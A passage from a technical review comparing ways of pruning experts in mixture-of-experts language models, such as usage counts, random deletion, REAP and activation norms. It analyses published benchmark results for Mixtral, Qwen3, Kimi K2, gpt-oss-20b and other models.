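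The gaps between usage-based and random deletion are 2.27 and 1.55 points with six experts, but only 0.58 and 0.23 points with four. When Lu and colleagues reran their own search for six experts with calibration sets of 2 to 256 sequences, the average ranged from 63.53% to 64.32%. Changing the calibration sample can therefore move the result by about 0.8 points, which is more than either of the four-expert gaps.

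The larger gaps come mostly from a few tests. One is RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another and has only 277 questions. In the base model with six experts, pruning by usage led to 26 fewer correct answers on RTE than random deletion, which accounts for more than half of the 2.27-point gap. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance affects its scores much less, and there pruning by usage scored 3.8 to 7.8 points lower than random deletion in all four settings. On the other six tests combined, pruning by usage scored higher in three of the four settings.

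Random deletion also beat the search on MMLU every time, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. This might mean that web text is a poor guide to which experts matter for exam questions. That would bias pruning by usage and the search, but not random deletion. Or the random sets may have been lucky. Lu and colleagues do not state how many random sets they drew or how much the results varied between them.

Jaiswal and colleagues provide some evidence that random deletion beat Lu and colleagues' search by luck. When Lu and colleagues removed half the experts from Mixtral's Instruct model, accuracy fell by 15.19 points with random deletion and 16.12 with their search. Jaiswal and colleagues also removed half of Mixtral's experts, and they report losses of 20.46 points with random deletion and 14.38 with the search. They do not name the test, but it is probably MMLU, because the same table includes another method's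 MMLU result.

Another of their experiments shows how much the result of random pruning can depend on which experts are chosen. They deleted one random expert from every layer of the base model, once as a complete pruning run and once as the first round of a longer one. The two procedures are identical at that stage, but perplexity on C4 was 11.25 in one run and 7.94 in the other, compared with 7.44 for the intact model. A few important experts could produce such a difference. Mixtral has one super expert, and deleting it alone cripples the model. Random pruning has a one in four chance of deleting any particular expert when it removes two of the eight in each layer, and a one in two chance when it removes four.

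The gap between usage and the search is better supported, because another group also found it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Mixtral 8x7B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B in *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. Their averages give MMLU more weight than Lu and colleagues' do.

| Model | Intact | Six experts: usage | Six experts: search | Four experts: usage | Four experts: search |
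|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.0 | 54.1 | 59.9 | 45.7 | 50.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.4 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

Mixtral 8x7B, pruned by usage to six experts, scored 56.6% on RTE and 77.2% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Lu and colleagues had found 57.4% and 77.0%, so the weak results on these tests are not due to one group's calibration sample. The comparison had no random baseline, so it does not show whether pruning by usage is better than pruning at random.

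Pruning by usage is sometimes only slightly worse than pruning by other criteria. When Lasby and colleagues removed about a quarter of the experts from Mixtral Instruct, the model pruned by usage averaged 70.4% on multiple-choice tests, compared with 71.5% for the models pruned by EAN and REAP. The reported spread was at most 0.2 points, so the 1.1-point difference is probably real.

### One expert at a time

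Comparing whole pruned models tests a ranking of experts only indirectly. Jaiswal and colleagues also measured something close to each expert's causal contribution. They removed each of the base model's 256 experts in turn, with the other 255 left in place, and plotted the resulting WikiText perplexity by layer and expert. Removing some experts made almost no difference, while removing others damaged the model abruptly. The experts whose removal caused this damage were the same across different tasks and datasets.

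Such a map could show directly how well usage predicts the effect of removing an expert, but Jaiswal and colleagues do not report how closely any score follows it. Instead, they pruned the model using 16 criteria, four from each of four families.

| Source of the evidence | What the four criteria measure |
|---|---|
| Weights | Similarity to other experts' weights; size of the expert's row in the router; how evenly the weight matrix spreads over its directions; size of the weights |
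| Routing | Usage frequency; how often two experts process the same token; share of the vocabulary an expert handles; overlap between two experts' input tokens |
| Outputs | Similarity to other experts' outputs; entropy; number of outliers; activation norm |
| Gradients | The same four measures, applied to the gradients of the expert's weights |

The experiments tested every criterion by deleting the lowest-scoring experts in one run and the highest-scoring experts in another. Each round removed one expert from every layer, briefly fine-tuned the model on C4, and measured the criterion again before the next round.

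Deleting the experts with the lowest activation norm worked best overall, closely followed by deleting those with the lowest gradient entropy, a measure of how widely the gradients vary. Both worked better than pruning by usage. Jaiswal and colleagues show the result for usage only as a curve, and their table of exact figures includes just the best criterion from each family. The best routing criterion was the overlap between input tokens. Deleting half of Mixtral Instruct's experts by that criterion gave a perplexity of 10.43 on C4, compared with 9.99 for activation norm and 7.82 for the intact model.

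That runner-up finds the two experts in a layer whose input tokens overlap most and deletes the less used one. Usage may thus be a reasonable way to choose between experts that do similar work, even if it is a poor way to rank a whole layer. Activation norm also rises with usage, so its advantage suggests that the size of the output adds useful information to the count, not that the count is irrelevant.

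The figure of 9.99 needs care. Jaiswal and colleagues list it in the same table as 15.21 for random deletion, but the random experts all went in a single step, and the model received no fine-tuning. Random deletion with the same rounds and fine-tuning gave 13.71. Their results for the base model separate these effects (perplexity on C4, 7.44 when intact):

| Procedure | Experts chosen by | 12.5% removed | 25% removed | 50% removed | 62.5% removed |
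|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Chance | 11.25 | 12.74 | 17.08 | 30.41 |
| Single step | Activation norm | 7.95 | 8.56 | 14.74 | 21.36 |
| Rounds | Chance | 7.94 | 10.98 | 15.85 | 18.79 |
| Rounds | Activation norm | 7.90 | 8.53 | 10.44 | 12.55 |
| Rounds with fine-tuning | Chance | 7.89 | 11.01 | 14.13 | 20.60 |
| Rounds with fine-tuning | Activation norm | 7.89 | 8.38 | 9.76 | 11.00 |

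With half the experts removed, measuring the activation norm again after each round lowered perplexity from 14.74 to 10.44, and fine-tuning lowered it only a little further, to 9.76. An expert's score from the intact model becomes outdated as other experts are removed, and single-step and round-by-round pruning chose very different experts. Random deletion uses no score, so its single-step and round-by-round results should differ only by chance, yet with 62.5% of experts removed, their perplexities were 30.41 and 18.79. When half the experts were removed in a single step, activation norm beat random deletion by 2.3 points, which is less than the gap between the two random draws with 12.5% removed.

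### Where counting works better

Muzio, Sun and He (2024), in *SEER-MoE*, report that pruning by counts worked on the same model. They tried plain usage counts and soft counting, which adds up the router's softmax probability for an expert over all tokens, including those the router did not send to it. With a quarter of Mixtral's experts removed, their best version lost 3.85 points on MMLU, compared with 6.17 for random deletion and 6.40 for Lu and colleagues' search. With half removed, the losses were 13.78, 15.19 and 16.12 respectively.

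The random and search figures exactly match the losses in Lu and colleagues' table for the Instruct model, so they come from a model that scored 68.87% before pruning. Muzio and colleagues' unpruned model scored 60.55% on a smaller set of 1,531 questions. The comparison therefore reflects differences in testing as well as method, and it relies on the same doubtful random baseline.

Comparisons within their own experiments are more informative. These are the points lost on MMLU with a quarter of the experts removed:

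| Count | Measured on | Same number from each layer | One ranking for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain usage | Each subject separately | 16.59 | 14.63 |
| Soft count | Each subject separately | 15.54 | 7.90 |
| Soft count | All subjects together | 12.80 | 3.85 |

The best result needed soft counting, a single ranking for the whole model, and counts from MMLU itself. Plain usage counts appear only in the runs that pruned a separate model for each subject, and those counts come from little text. When every layer had to lose the same number of experts, as in Lu and colleagues' test, even pruning by the soft count from all subjects lowered the score by 12.80 points.

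A single ranking may help because Mixtral's usage is mostly even but has exceptions. On MMLU, Muzio and colleagues found that the router barely used one expert in each of layers 22 and 23. Pruning by a single ranking can remove such experts and spare layers in which all eight are used often, while pruning a fixed number per layer removes some heavily used experts. This can't be the whole explanation, since switching to a single ranking improved results for plain usage by only two points. Soft counting also raises the score of an expert that often narrowly misses selection, and the router is likely to choose that expert once others are removed. However, Jaiswal and colleagues found that a single ranking pruned some layers heavily and left others untouched, which made fine-tuning less effective.

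Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *EAC-MoE*, use counts from the input that the model is currently processing. For a prompt of l tokens, in a layer that selects K of N experts per token, their method skips any expert whose count c satisfies

$$c < \alpha \, \frac{lK}{N}$$

The fraction is the average number of tokens per expert, and an expert is skipped if its count is below α times that average. For a 1,000-token prompt in Mixtral, the average is 250, so α = 0.3 skips experts with fewer than 75 tokens and α = 0.7 skips those with fewer than 175. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

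| Model | Intact | α = 0.3 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.64 | 72.19 | 58.22 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 69.62 | 69.27 | 67.95 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 61.38 | 61.28 | 60.41 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 64.72 | 64.64 | 63.87 |

The milder setting works because, as noted earlier, an expert's total contribution is its usage times its contribution per use. In Mixtral, each expert the method skips would have processed less than 7.5% of the prompt's tokens, so skipping it does little total harm unless it matters a great deal on those few tokens. The usage counts also come from the prompt itself, so an expert that is rarely used on web text but often used on this prompt is kept. The method doesn't have to skip a fixed number of experts, and it skips none if the router spreads the prompt's tokens evenly.

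Chen and colleagues point out that the stricter setting fails in Mixtral because most of its experts have similar usage. Raising the threshold towards the average skips many experts at once, each with up to 17.5% of the tokens. Usage in the other three models is more uneven, and in DeepSeekMoE 16B the same setting skipped about 38% of the experts with a loss of one point. The method works only while the model processes a prompt, because during generation the model processes one token at a time and there is no sequence over which to count usage.

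Lu and colleagues' own skipping method, which compares the two gate weights for each token, also did much less harm than deleting experts by usage. Skipping omits roughly a quarter of all expert runs and lowered the base model's average from 67.58% to 66.37%. Deleting the two least-used experts in each layer removes at most a quarter of the original runs but lowered the average to 60.77%. Unlike deletion, skipping still runs an expert on the tokens where its gate weight is high.

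## Pruning by usage in models with many small experts

A layer with 128 or more experts has too many possible sets of experts to keep for engineers to test them all, so they have to rely on a score. Lasby and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared usage, EAN and REAP on models with up to 384 experts per layer. They deleted 25% or 50% of the routed experts in every layer and did not retrain the models.

For the coding tests, they measured the experts' scores on Evol-CodeAlpaca, a collection of programming exercises with answers. The smaller models processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about two million tokens. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 160 experts per layer, received 12,228 samples of up to 16,384 tokens, including examples of tool use and software repair. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on EvalPlus, which asks for short Python functions, and LiveCodeBench,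 which consists of competition problems.

| Model | Intact | 25% removed: usage | 25%: EAN | 25%: REAP | 50% removed: usage | 50%: EAN | 50%: REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 59.7 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 66.0 | 54.4 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 1.1 | 60.7 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 65.9 | 30.3 | 60.5 | 66.4 | 6.2 | 51.3 | 64.6 |

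When a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts are removed, all three scores keep the model within 0.6 points of its original accuracy, so measuring outputs as well as usage brings no benefit on these tests. When half are removed, accuracy falls by 11 points with pruning by usage and by 2.4 points with REAP. Pruning by usage severely damages the two largest models. Qwen3-Coder-480B can hardly write a working program after losing half its experts this way, but it keeps nearly all its ability when the same share is pruned with REAP. Kimi K2 loses more than half its score when only 25% of its experts are pruned by usage, and loses nothing with REAP.

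Pruning by usage also does badly on longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. Kimi K2 fixes 55.4% of them when intact. With 25% of its experts pruned, it fixes none if the experts were chosen by usage, 56.2% with EAN and 58.0% with REAP. On a test of tool use, Qwen3-Coder-480B scores 69.0% when intact. With half its experts pruned, it scores 19.7% with usage, 65.9% with EAN and 67.4% with REAP. Results in mathematics are less consistent. With half its experts pruned by usage, Qwen3-30B averages 87.1%, almost the same as with REAP (87.5%), but GLM-4.5-Air drops to 61.3%, compared with 87.3% with REAP.

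Like a count, EAN favours frequently used experts, yet it comes close to REAP in most of these tests and does slightly better on tool use in Kimi K2 at both pruning rates. The count's main flaw in these models is therefore that it ignores everything except usage. Some rarely chosen experts must have outputs so large that the model needs them. Where pruning by count led to a score of zero, it may even have deleted a super expert, which EAN and REAP would have kept because of its extreme outputs. Comparing the lists of deleted experts would show whether this happened.

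The experiment does not show whether counting fails because a model is large. The two largest models had different calibration text, their weights were stored at lower precision, and each result comes from a single run. GLM-4.5-Air has the same number of routed experts per layer as Qwen3-30B, but it lost far more performance when pruning by usage removed half of them.

### A second test, with random deletion

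Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, repeated the comparison with a random baseline and three calibration samples per setting. Their calibration text consisted of each model's own correct solutions, including the reasoning that led to them. These are the LiveCodeBench results:

| Model | Intact | 25% removed: random | 25%: usage | 25%: REAP | 50% removed: random | 50%: usage | 50%: REAP |
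|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.6 | 0.0 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 66.7 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 65.3 | 22.4 | 32.2 | 64.2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 49.9 |

The random columns show how much information the usage counts contain. Deleting a quarter of the experts at random leaves both Qwen3 models unable to solve any problems, while deleting the least-used quarter does little or no harm. In Mixtral, however, deletion by usage did worse than random deletion when Markovic-Voronov and colleagues removed two of the eight experts in each layer. The intact model solved 47.6% of a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K), compared with 20.2% after random deletion and 9.0% after deletion by usage. These are averages over five runs, so the gap is probably not due to one lucky random draw. With four experts removed per layer, deletion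 by usage did better, at 8.8% compared with 3.1% for random deletion.

Model size does not explain where pruning by usage count fails. With half the experts removed, the 235-billion-parameter model keeps two thirds of its coding score, while the 30-billion-parameter model keeps almost none. GLM-4.5-Air, which is between them in size, loses half its score with only 25% of its experts removed.

How much a model has to write may matter more. Lasby and colleagues pruned half the experts from Qwen3-30B by usage and measured 23.6% on LiveCodeBench, while Markovic-Voronov and colleagues measured 1.9%. The intact model scored 30.2% in the first study and 60.6% in the second, which suggests that it reasoned at greater length in the second. Longer reasoning gives a pruned model more chances to make mistakes. The two studies also used different calibration text and different editions of the test, so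 this explanation is only a guess.

### Why leave out how often an expert is used?

REAP's success is puzzling, because leaving out usage is a mistake if the aim is to keep the total error in a single layer's output low. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how far removing each expert would move its layer's output on half a million tokens of web text, including the effects of replacement experts and new gate weights. They compared the resulting ranking with a simpler score, which multiplies the gate weight by the length of the expert's output vector for each token the expert processes, then sums the results. This is REAP without the division by the number of tokens, so it keeps usage. The two methods usually agreed on about 95% or more of the experts to delete, and on roughly 85% in the worst case. On the calibration text,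 then, the sum closely matches the ranking by calculated error, and dividing by usage makes the match worse.

Comparing REAP with EAN cannot show what the division does, because REAP also brings in the gate weight. Liu and colleagues separate the two changes by writing the scores as one family:

$$S_i(b,\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{n_i^{\,b}} \sum_{t \in X_i} g_i(t)^{\alpha}\, \lVert E_i(u_t)\rVert^{\beta}$$

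Setting b = 0 keeps usage in the score, and setting b = 1 divides the score by usage to give an average. The exponents α and β set how much the gate weight and the output length count, and an exponent of zero removes that factor. The family includes a new score, MAN (mean activation norm), which is an expert's average output length. MAN is EAN divided by usage, and REAP is MAN with the gate weight included.

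Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B, calibrating once on web text from C4 and once on programming exercises. The last two columns show the percentage of EvalPlus problems the pruned model solved. The intact model solved 87.1%.

| Score | b, α, β | Calibrated on web text | Calibrated on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
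| Gate sum | 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 85.1 |
| EAN | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 86.4 |
| MAN | 1, 0, 1 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| REAP | 1, 1, 1 | 59.9 | 85.2 |

Dividing by usage hardly matters when the calibration text matches the test, but when it does not, a model pruned without the division cannot program, while one pruned with it programs almost as well as before. Including the gate weight lowers performance in that case, since REAP scores 27 points below MAN. How often the router picks an expert depends heavily on the text. The weight the router assigns depends on the text less, and the length of the expert's output vector when it runs depends on it less still. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by comparing which experts each score would delete after calibration on web text, code and mathematics. The three lists overlapped most for scores that average over an expert's own tokens and ignore the gate weight.

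Averaging lowers scores on text that the calibration set does cover. After calibration on web text, the Qwen3 model pruned by usage scored 63.2% on a writing test, close to the intact model's 64.4%, while the one pruned by MAN scored 57.0%. In OLMoE, averaging lowered scores even on code. With matched calibration text, the model solved 34.5% of the EvalPlus problems after pruning by EAN and 24.3% after pruning by MAN.

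Liu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging when nobody knows what the pruned model will be used for, and keeping usage and gate weight when the task is known and the text matches it. Their evidence for the first recommendation is stronger. In six comparisons with matched text, scores that combine all three factors had the best average rank in three, while EAN, REAP and MAN each ranked best in one.

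In *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested the same scores on Qwen3.5-122B, which has 256 experts per layer. One calibration set consisted of records of an AI agent repairing software. The table compares the pruned models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, and on GSM8K, which has little to do with the calibration text.

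| Score | SWE-Bench Pro, 25% removed | SWE-Bench Pro, 50% removed | GSM8K, 25% removed | GSM8K, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 50.2 | 50.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Usage | 50.9 | 45.6 | 34.1 | 2.5 |
| EAN | 49.6 | 51.8 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| MAN | 51.8 | 44.9 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| REAP | 51.6 | 46.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

A model with a quarter of its experts pruned by usage still repairs software as well as the original but fails two thirds of school mathematics problems. Testing it only on software repair, the task it was calibrated for, would miss this loss. With half the experts removed, EAN scores five points higher than REAP on software repair but 45 points lower on mathematics. By leaving out usage, REAP loses some accuracy on the subject of the calibration text but keeps more of the abilities that the text does not cover.

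Pruning by usage also failed on matched text, so insurance against unfamiliar text cannot explain every result. Tseng and colleagues found that removing the quarter of GLM-4.5-Air's experts used least on programming exercises cut its SWE-Bench Pro score from 28.7% to 1.1%. Pruning by EAN, MAN or REAP instead left the score above 32%. As in Kimi K2, including output length in the pruning score prevented the collapse, whether or not the pruning score averaged out usage.

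Averaging may also correct for a calibration set that is too narrow even within its subject. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested this with their own method, which looks for the set of survivors that best reproduces the layer's output. In one version, every token's error e(t) counts equally. In the other, each token has a weight equal to the sum of 1/n over the experts that process it, where n is the number of tokens each of those experts receives. Apart from an adjustment for the length of each sequence, the weighted total can be rearranged expert by expert:

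$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{i\,:\,t \in X_i} \frac{1}{n_i}\Big)\, e(t) \;=\; \sum_i \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t \in X_i} e(t)$$

The right-hand side adds up the average error on each expert's tokens, so a rarely used expert counts as much as a busy one. REAP also averages this way. Averaging improved the results in five of six settings for Qwen3-235B, by up to 9 points, and in five of six for GLM-4.5-Air, by up to 2.7. For Qwen3-30B it helped in only three of six, and in one setting it lowered the score by 5 points. The larger Qwen3 model writes longer solutions, so the fixed number of tokens covered fewer problems. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues suggest that a few long solutions made some experts look busier than they would across a wider range of problems.

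A further possibility is that usage overstates the harm because other experts can do much of a busy expert's work. No score in the family of Liu and colleagues accounts for this redundancy. *FN-Prune* (2026) states the error from renormalising, derived earlier for REAP, in terms of the intact layer's output y:

$$y' - y = \frac{g_j}{1-g_j}\,(y - E_j)$$

Every term on the right-hand side is available from the intact model, so one pass is enough to measure how much an expert's output overlaps with the layer's. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of such overlap in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*. They recorded the average output of every expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B and estimated how many independent directions these averages occupy in each layer. The estimate never exceeded 65% of the number of experts. However, their measures also fall when some output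 vectors are much longer than others, so part of the gap may not be overlap. The finding also doesn't show that the overlapping experts are the heavily used ones, which this explanation of REAP's success requires.

### Nearly even routing in gpt-oss-20b

Usage counts barely distinguish the experts in gpt-oss-20b because its routing is nearly uniform. The model has 24 layers of 32 experts and selects four per token. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues measured the entropy of the router's probabilities, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly across experts. The average was 4.54 bits out of a possible 5, roughly equivalent to a choice among 23 equally likely experts. For Mixtral it was 2.23 bits out of 3, equivalent to about five of its eight experts. Within any one subject, each expert in gpt-oss-20b received between 2.8% and 3.8% of the router's total probability, compared with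 an even share of 3.1%.

They then removed a quarter of the experts. "Router mass" in the table is the router's probability for each expert, summed over all tokens, much like the soft counts that Muzio and colleagues used for Mixtral. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Experts chosen by | WikiText-2 perplexity | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
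|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 126.0 | 88.9 | 76.7 | 64.5 | 84.0 |
| Chance | 41.0 | 78.5 | 33.3 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Router mass | 83.3 | 83.2 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 80.3 |
| REAP | 145.0 | 89.3 | 73.3 | 47.7 | 77.4 |
| MESA | 107.1 | 92.9 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 79.5 |

REAP preserves performance on competition mathematics far better than pruning by router mass does, but it does worse on science questions. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest that REAP mostly reflects the length of each expert's output vector, because the router's probabilities are nearly equal, and that experts with long output vectors matter more for calculation than for recalling facts.

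The tests are too small to support much of this. The gap between REAP and router mass is eight of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. On GPQA Diamond it is nine points, or about 18 of 198 questions, which is less than twice the standard error of roughly five points. The paper describes these accuracies as averages over five runs in one place and as single-run results in another. The AIME scores all equal whole numbers of problems, which would rarely happen with averages over five runs. The two methods also differed in more than how they scored experts, because REAP ranked all the model's experts in one list while router mass removed the same number from each layer.

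Results from another model contradict the suggested pattern. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also pruned Gemma-4-26B, whose routing is much less even. On that model, router mass did better than REAP on AIME (50.0% against 35.6%) but worse on GPQA (46.6% against 53.5%). Which pruning score better preserves a given ability seems to depend on the model.

MESA, the method they propose, uses router mass measured separately for six subjects. It starts from the overall mass and marks the lowest quarter of experts for deletion. It then calculates how much of each subject's router mass goes to those experts, finds the subject that would lose the largest share, and raises the scores of the experts used for that subject. After 20 rounds, it keeps the list with the smallest worst-case loss. Although MESA doesn't use the experts' outputs, it did better than REAP on seven of 11 tests in gpt-oss-20b and on ten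 of 11 in Gemma-4-26B, so traffic can be informative when measured by subject. In Mixtral, however, it kept only 63% of the intact model's average accuracy, while REAP kept 98%.

gpt-oss-20b's traffic may be less even than its entropy implies. A router that gives one expert 4% and every other expert about 3% on each token has nearly maximal entropy, yet it selects that one expert every time. In OLMoE, for example, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues measured entropy at 92.5% of the maximum, higher than gpt-oss-20b's 90.8%, although Xie and colleagues had found the model's usage mostly uneven. Counting selections would reveal such differences, which are hidden when probabilities are added up. The results for router mass therefore do not show how plain usage would have performed.

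One of the paper's figures is also hard to reconcile with even traffic. The quarter of experts that MESA deletes receives at most 4.9% of any subject's router mass. If every expert received at least 2.8%, eight experts per layer would receive at least 22%. Either the two figures measure different things or the traffic is much less even than the paper describes.

The cause of the flat probabilities is uncertain too. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute them to the load-balancing coefficient of 0.9, for which they cite OpenAI's model card. Software for running open models often includes such a coefficient as a default setting for further training. If 0.9 is only such a default, it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained the model. Their explanation would then fail, though the entropy measurements would still be valid.

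### Lower perplexity, worse answers

Among the gpt-oss-20b configurations with a reported perplexity, random deletion had the lowest perplexity and the lowest GSM8K score. An evolutionary search scored 0.2 points lower on GSM8K, but Kapusuzoglu and colleagues give no perplexity for it. REAP raised perplexity above that of the intact model but preserved GSM8K accuracy. Across the five configurations, higher perplexity went with higher GSM8K accuracy (rank correlation 0.70), although five points are too few to establish a trend. In Mixtral, higher perplexity generally went with lower accuracy. REAP raised perplexity from 4.8 to 6.0 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.5% to 64.3%. Random deletion resulted in a perplexity of 8.3 and an accuracy of 52.6%, and pruning by router mass resulted in 14.4 and 24.6%.

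Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the drop in perplexity to the router giving many experts nearly equal scores. When 32 experts score about the same, the choice of four is close to arbitrary, and they argue that a smaller pool makes the router more likely to pick the strongest. This does not fit how top-k routing works, because deleting an expert within a layer can only replace it with one that the router had ranked lower. If "strongest" means something other than the router's ranking, the explanation still does not account for why random deletion, which does not favor the strongest experts, lowered perplexity the most.

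Overconfidence would be a simpler explanation. The intact model's perplexity of 126 on Wikipedia articles is very high for a model that solves three quarters of the AIME problems, so it must often give the actual next word a tiny probability, which raises perplexity sharply. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.0001 the other half. It gets half the tokens right, but its perplexity is about 105. A second model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.05, and some other token a higher one, gets no tokens right but has a perplexity of only 20.

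Random deletion could make gpt-oss-20b more like the second model by making its predictions less confident. This would lower its perplexity on text it predicts badly, but would also make an error more likely somewhere in a long calculation. Measuring how much probability each pruned model gives to its top prediction on the Wikipedia articles would test this explanation.

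## Rarely used experts on which a domain depends

When Lasby and colleagues deleted the quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts that the router used least on web text, the model could no longer write a working program. When they instead chose which experts to delete by counting usage on programming exercises, the model could program almost as well as before. Some experts that the router rarely uses on web text must be essential for code. The router may use these experts often on code, in which case counting usage on code would show their importance. Or it may rarely use them even on code, while the model depends on them for the few tokens they process.

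To state the difference exactly, let $f_i^D$ be the usage frequency of expert i on text from domain D, and let $w_D$ be the share of the calibration text that comes from D. The usage an engineer measures is a weighted average over domains:

$$f_i = \sum_D w_D \, f_i^D$$

The harm that removing the expert does to one domain is still usage times contribution per use, with both measured inside that domain:

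$$\Delta L_i^D = f_i^D \, c_i^D$$

An expert can be rarely used overall because the domain that uses it has a small $w_D$. An expert that is rarely used within a domain has a small $f_i^D$, and it can matter there only if $c_i^D$ is very large.

Suppose a layer has 128 experts and selects eight per token, so that an average expert handles 6.25% of tokens, and 1% of the calibration text is mathematics. Expert X processes 30% of the mathematical tokens and 0.5% of all others, or 0.8% of tokens overall. Expert Y processes 0.5% of tokens everywhere, including in mathematics. Removing X raises the loss by 0.05 nats on each mathematical token it processes, which averages 0.015 nats over all mathematical tokens. Removing Y raises the loss by 4 nats on each mathematical token it processes, leaving the correct token with about 2% of its earlier probability, and this averages 0.020 nats over all mathematical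 tokens. Both experts are rarely used on the calibration text as a whole. Measuring usage on mathematics alone would save X, which would then rank among the most used experts in the layer, but Y would still rank near the bottom and would be saved only by a score that measures something other than usage.

### Choosing experts on mathematics instead of web text

Lu and colleagues searched twice for the best set of experts to keep in Mixtral, once using web text from C4 and once using MATH, a set of competition problems with solutions. They then tested the pruned models on GSM8K, which has easier, school-level problems from a different source. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with five worked examples in the prompt.

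| Model | Experts kept | Random | Search on C4 | Search on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 58.61 | 58.61 | 58.61 |
| Base | 6 | 36.39 | 41.02 | 51.25 |
| Base | 4 | 0.68 | 24.87 | 37.07 |
| Instruct | 8 | 63.46 | 63.46 | 63.46 |
| Instruct | 6 | 39.80 | 48.52 | 58.38 |
| Instruct | 4 | 0.76 | 30.40 | 47.01 |

Switching to mathematical calibration text raised scores by 10 to 17 points with the same method and number of experts. In the base model with six experts, this recovered more than half of the loss from pruning. Losses of 5 to 22 points still remained across the four settings. Removing any quarter of Mixtral's experts may hurt its performance in mathematics.

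The two searches agreed more often than chance would predict. They kept identical sets of experts in four of the 32 layers, while two random choices from the 28 possible sets per layer would match in only about one. This count treats sets that differ by a single expert as a mismatch. The remaining differences were still enough to lower the score by ten points.

The experiment supports only indirectly the claim that an expert can be rarely used overall but often used in one domain. An expert that processes more of the calibration tokens usually has more effect on the output error that the search minimises, but that effect also depends on everything else about the expert's output. Lu and colleagues do not report whether the experts that only the mathematical search kept were used more often on mathematics.

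### Usage counted on web text and on code

Lasby and colleagues compared calibration texts for pruning experts by how often they are used. They pruned three models, including Qwen3-30B, once with usage counts from C4 and once with counts from programming exercises. ERNIE-4.5-21B, from Baidu, has 64 routed experts per layer and selects six. The table gives average accuracy on their coding tests and on eight multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

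| Model | Experts removed by usage | Coding: counted on web text | Coding: counted on code | Multiple choice: counted on web text | Multiple choice: counted on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 58.1 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 0.0 | 57.6 | 70.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 0.0 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 48.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | None | 54.6 | 54.6 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
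| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 25% | 13.7 | 48.6 | 65.7 | 64.8 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 50% | 0.0 | 36.9 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Mixtral Instruct | None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 25% | 23.3 | 26.9 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 50% | 9.0 | 13.2 | 62.7 | 64.9 |

Qwen3-30B with a quarter of its experts removed is the clearest case of a domain depending on experts that are rarely used overall. Removing the experts least used on web text preserves the multiple-choice scores but destroys coding ability. Removing those least used on code preserves coding ability but lowers the multiple-choice scores by 12 points. The experts least used on code therefore include many that the model needs for general questions, and counting usage on web text identifies them. In this model, usage was a good guide to which experts mattered for the kind of text it was counted on.

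Lasby and colleagues say that using web text slightly improves multiple-choice scores, and in the other two models the effect was slight or absent. ERNIE loses six or seven points on multiple choice when a quarter of its experts are removed, whichever text was used to count how often each expert is used. The wrong calibration text cannot explain that loss, unless the web text, C4, is also a poor match for exam questions. ERNIE's coding scores still depend heavily on the text. In Mixtral, with a quarter of the experts removed, the choice of text changes scores by less than four points on both multiple choice and coding.

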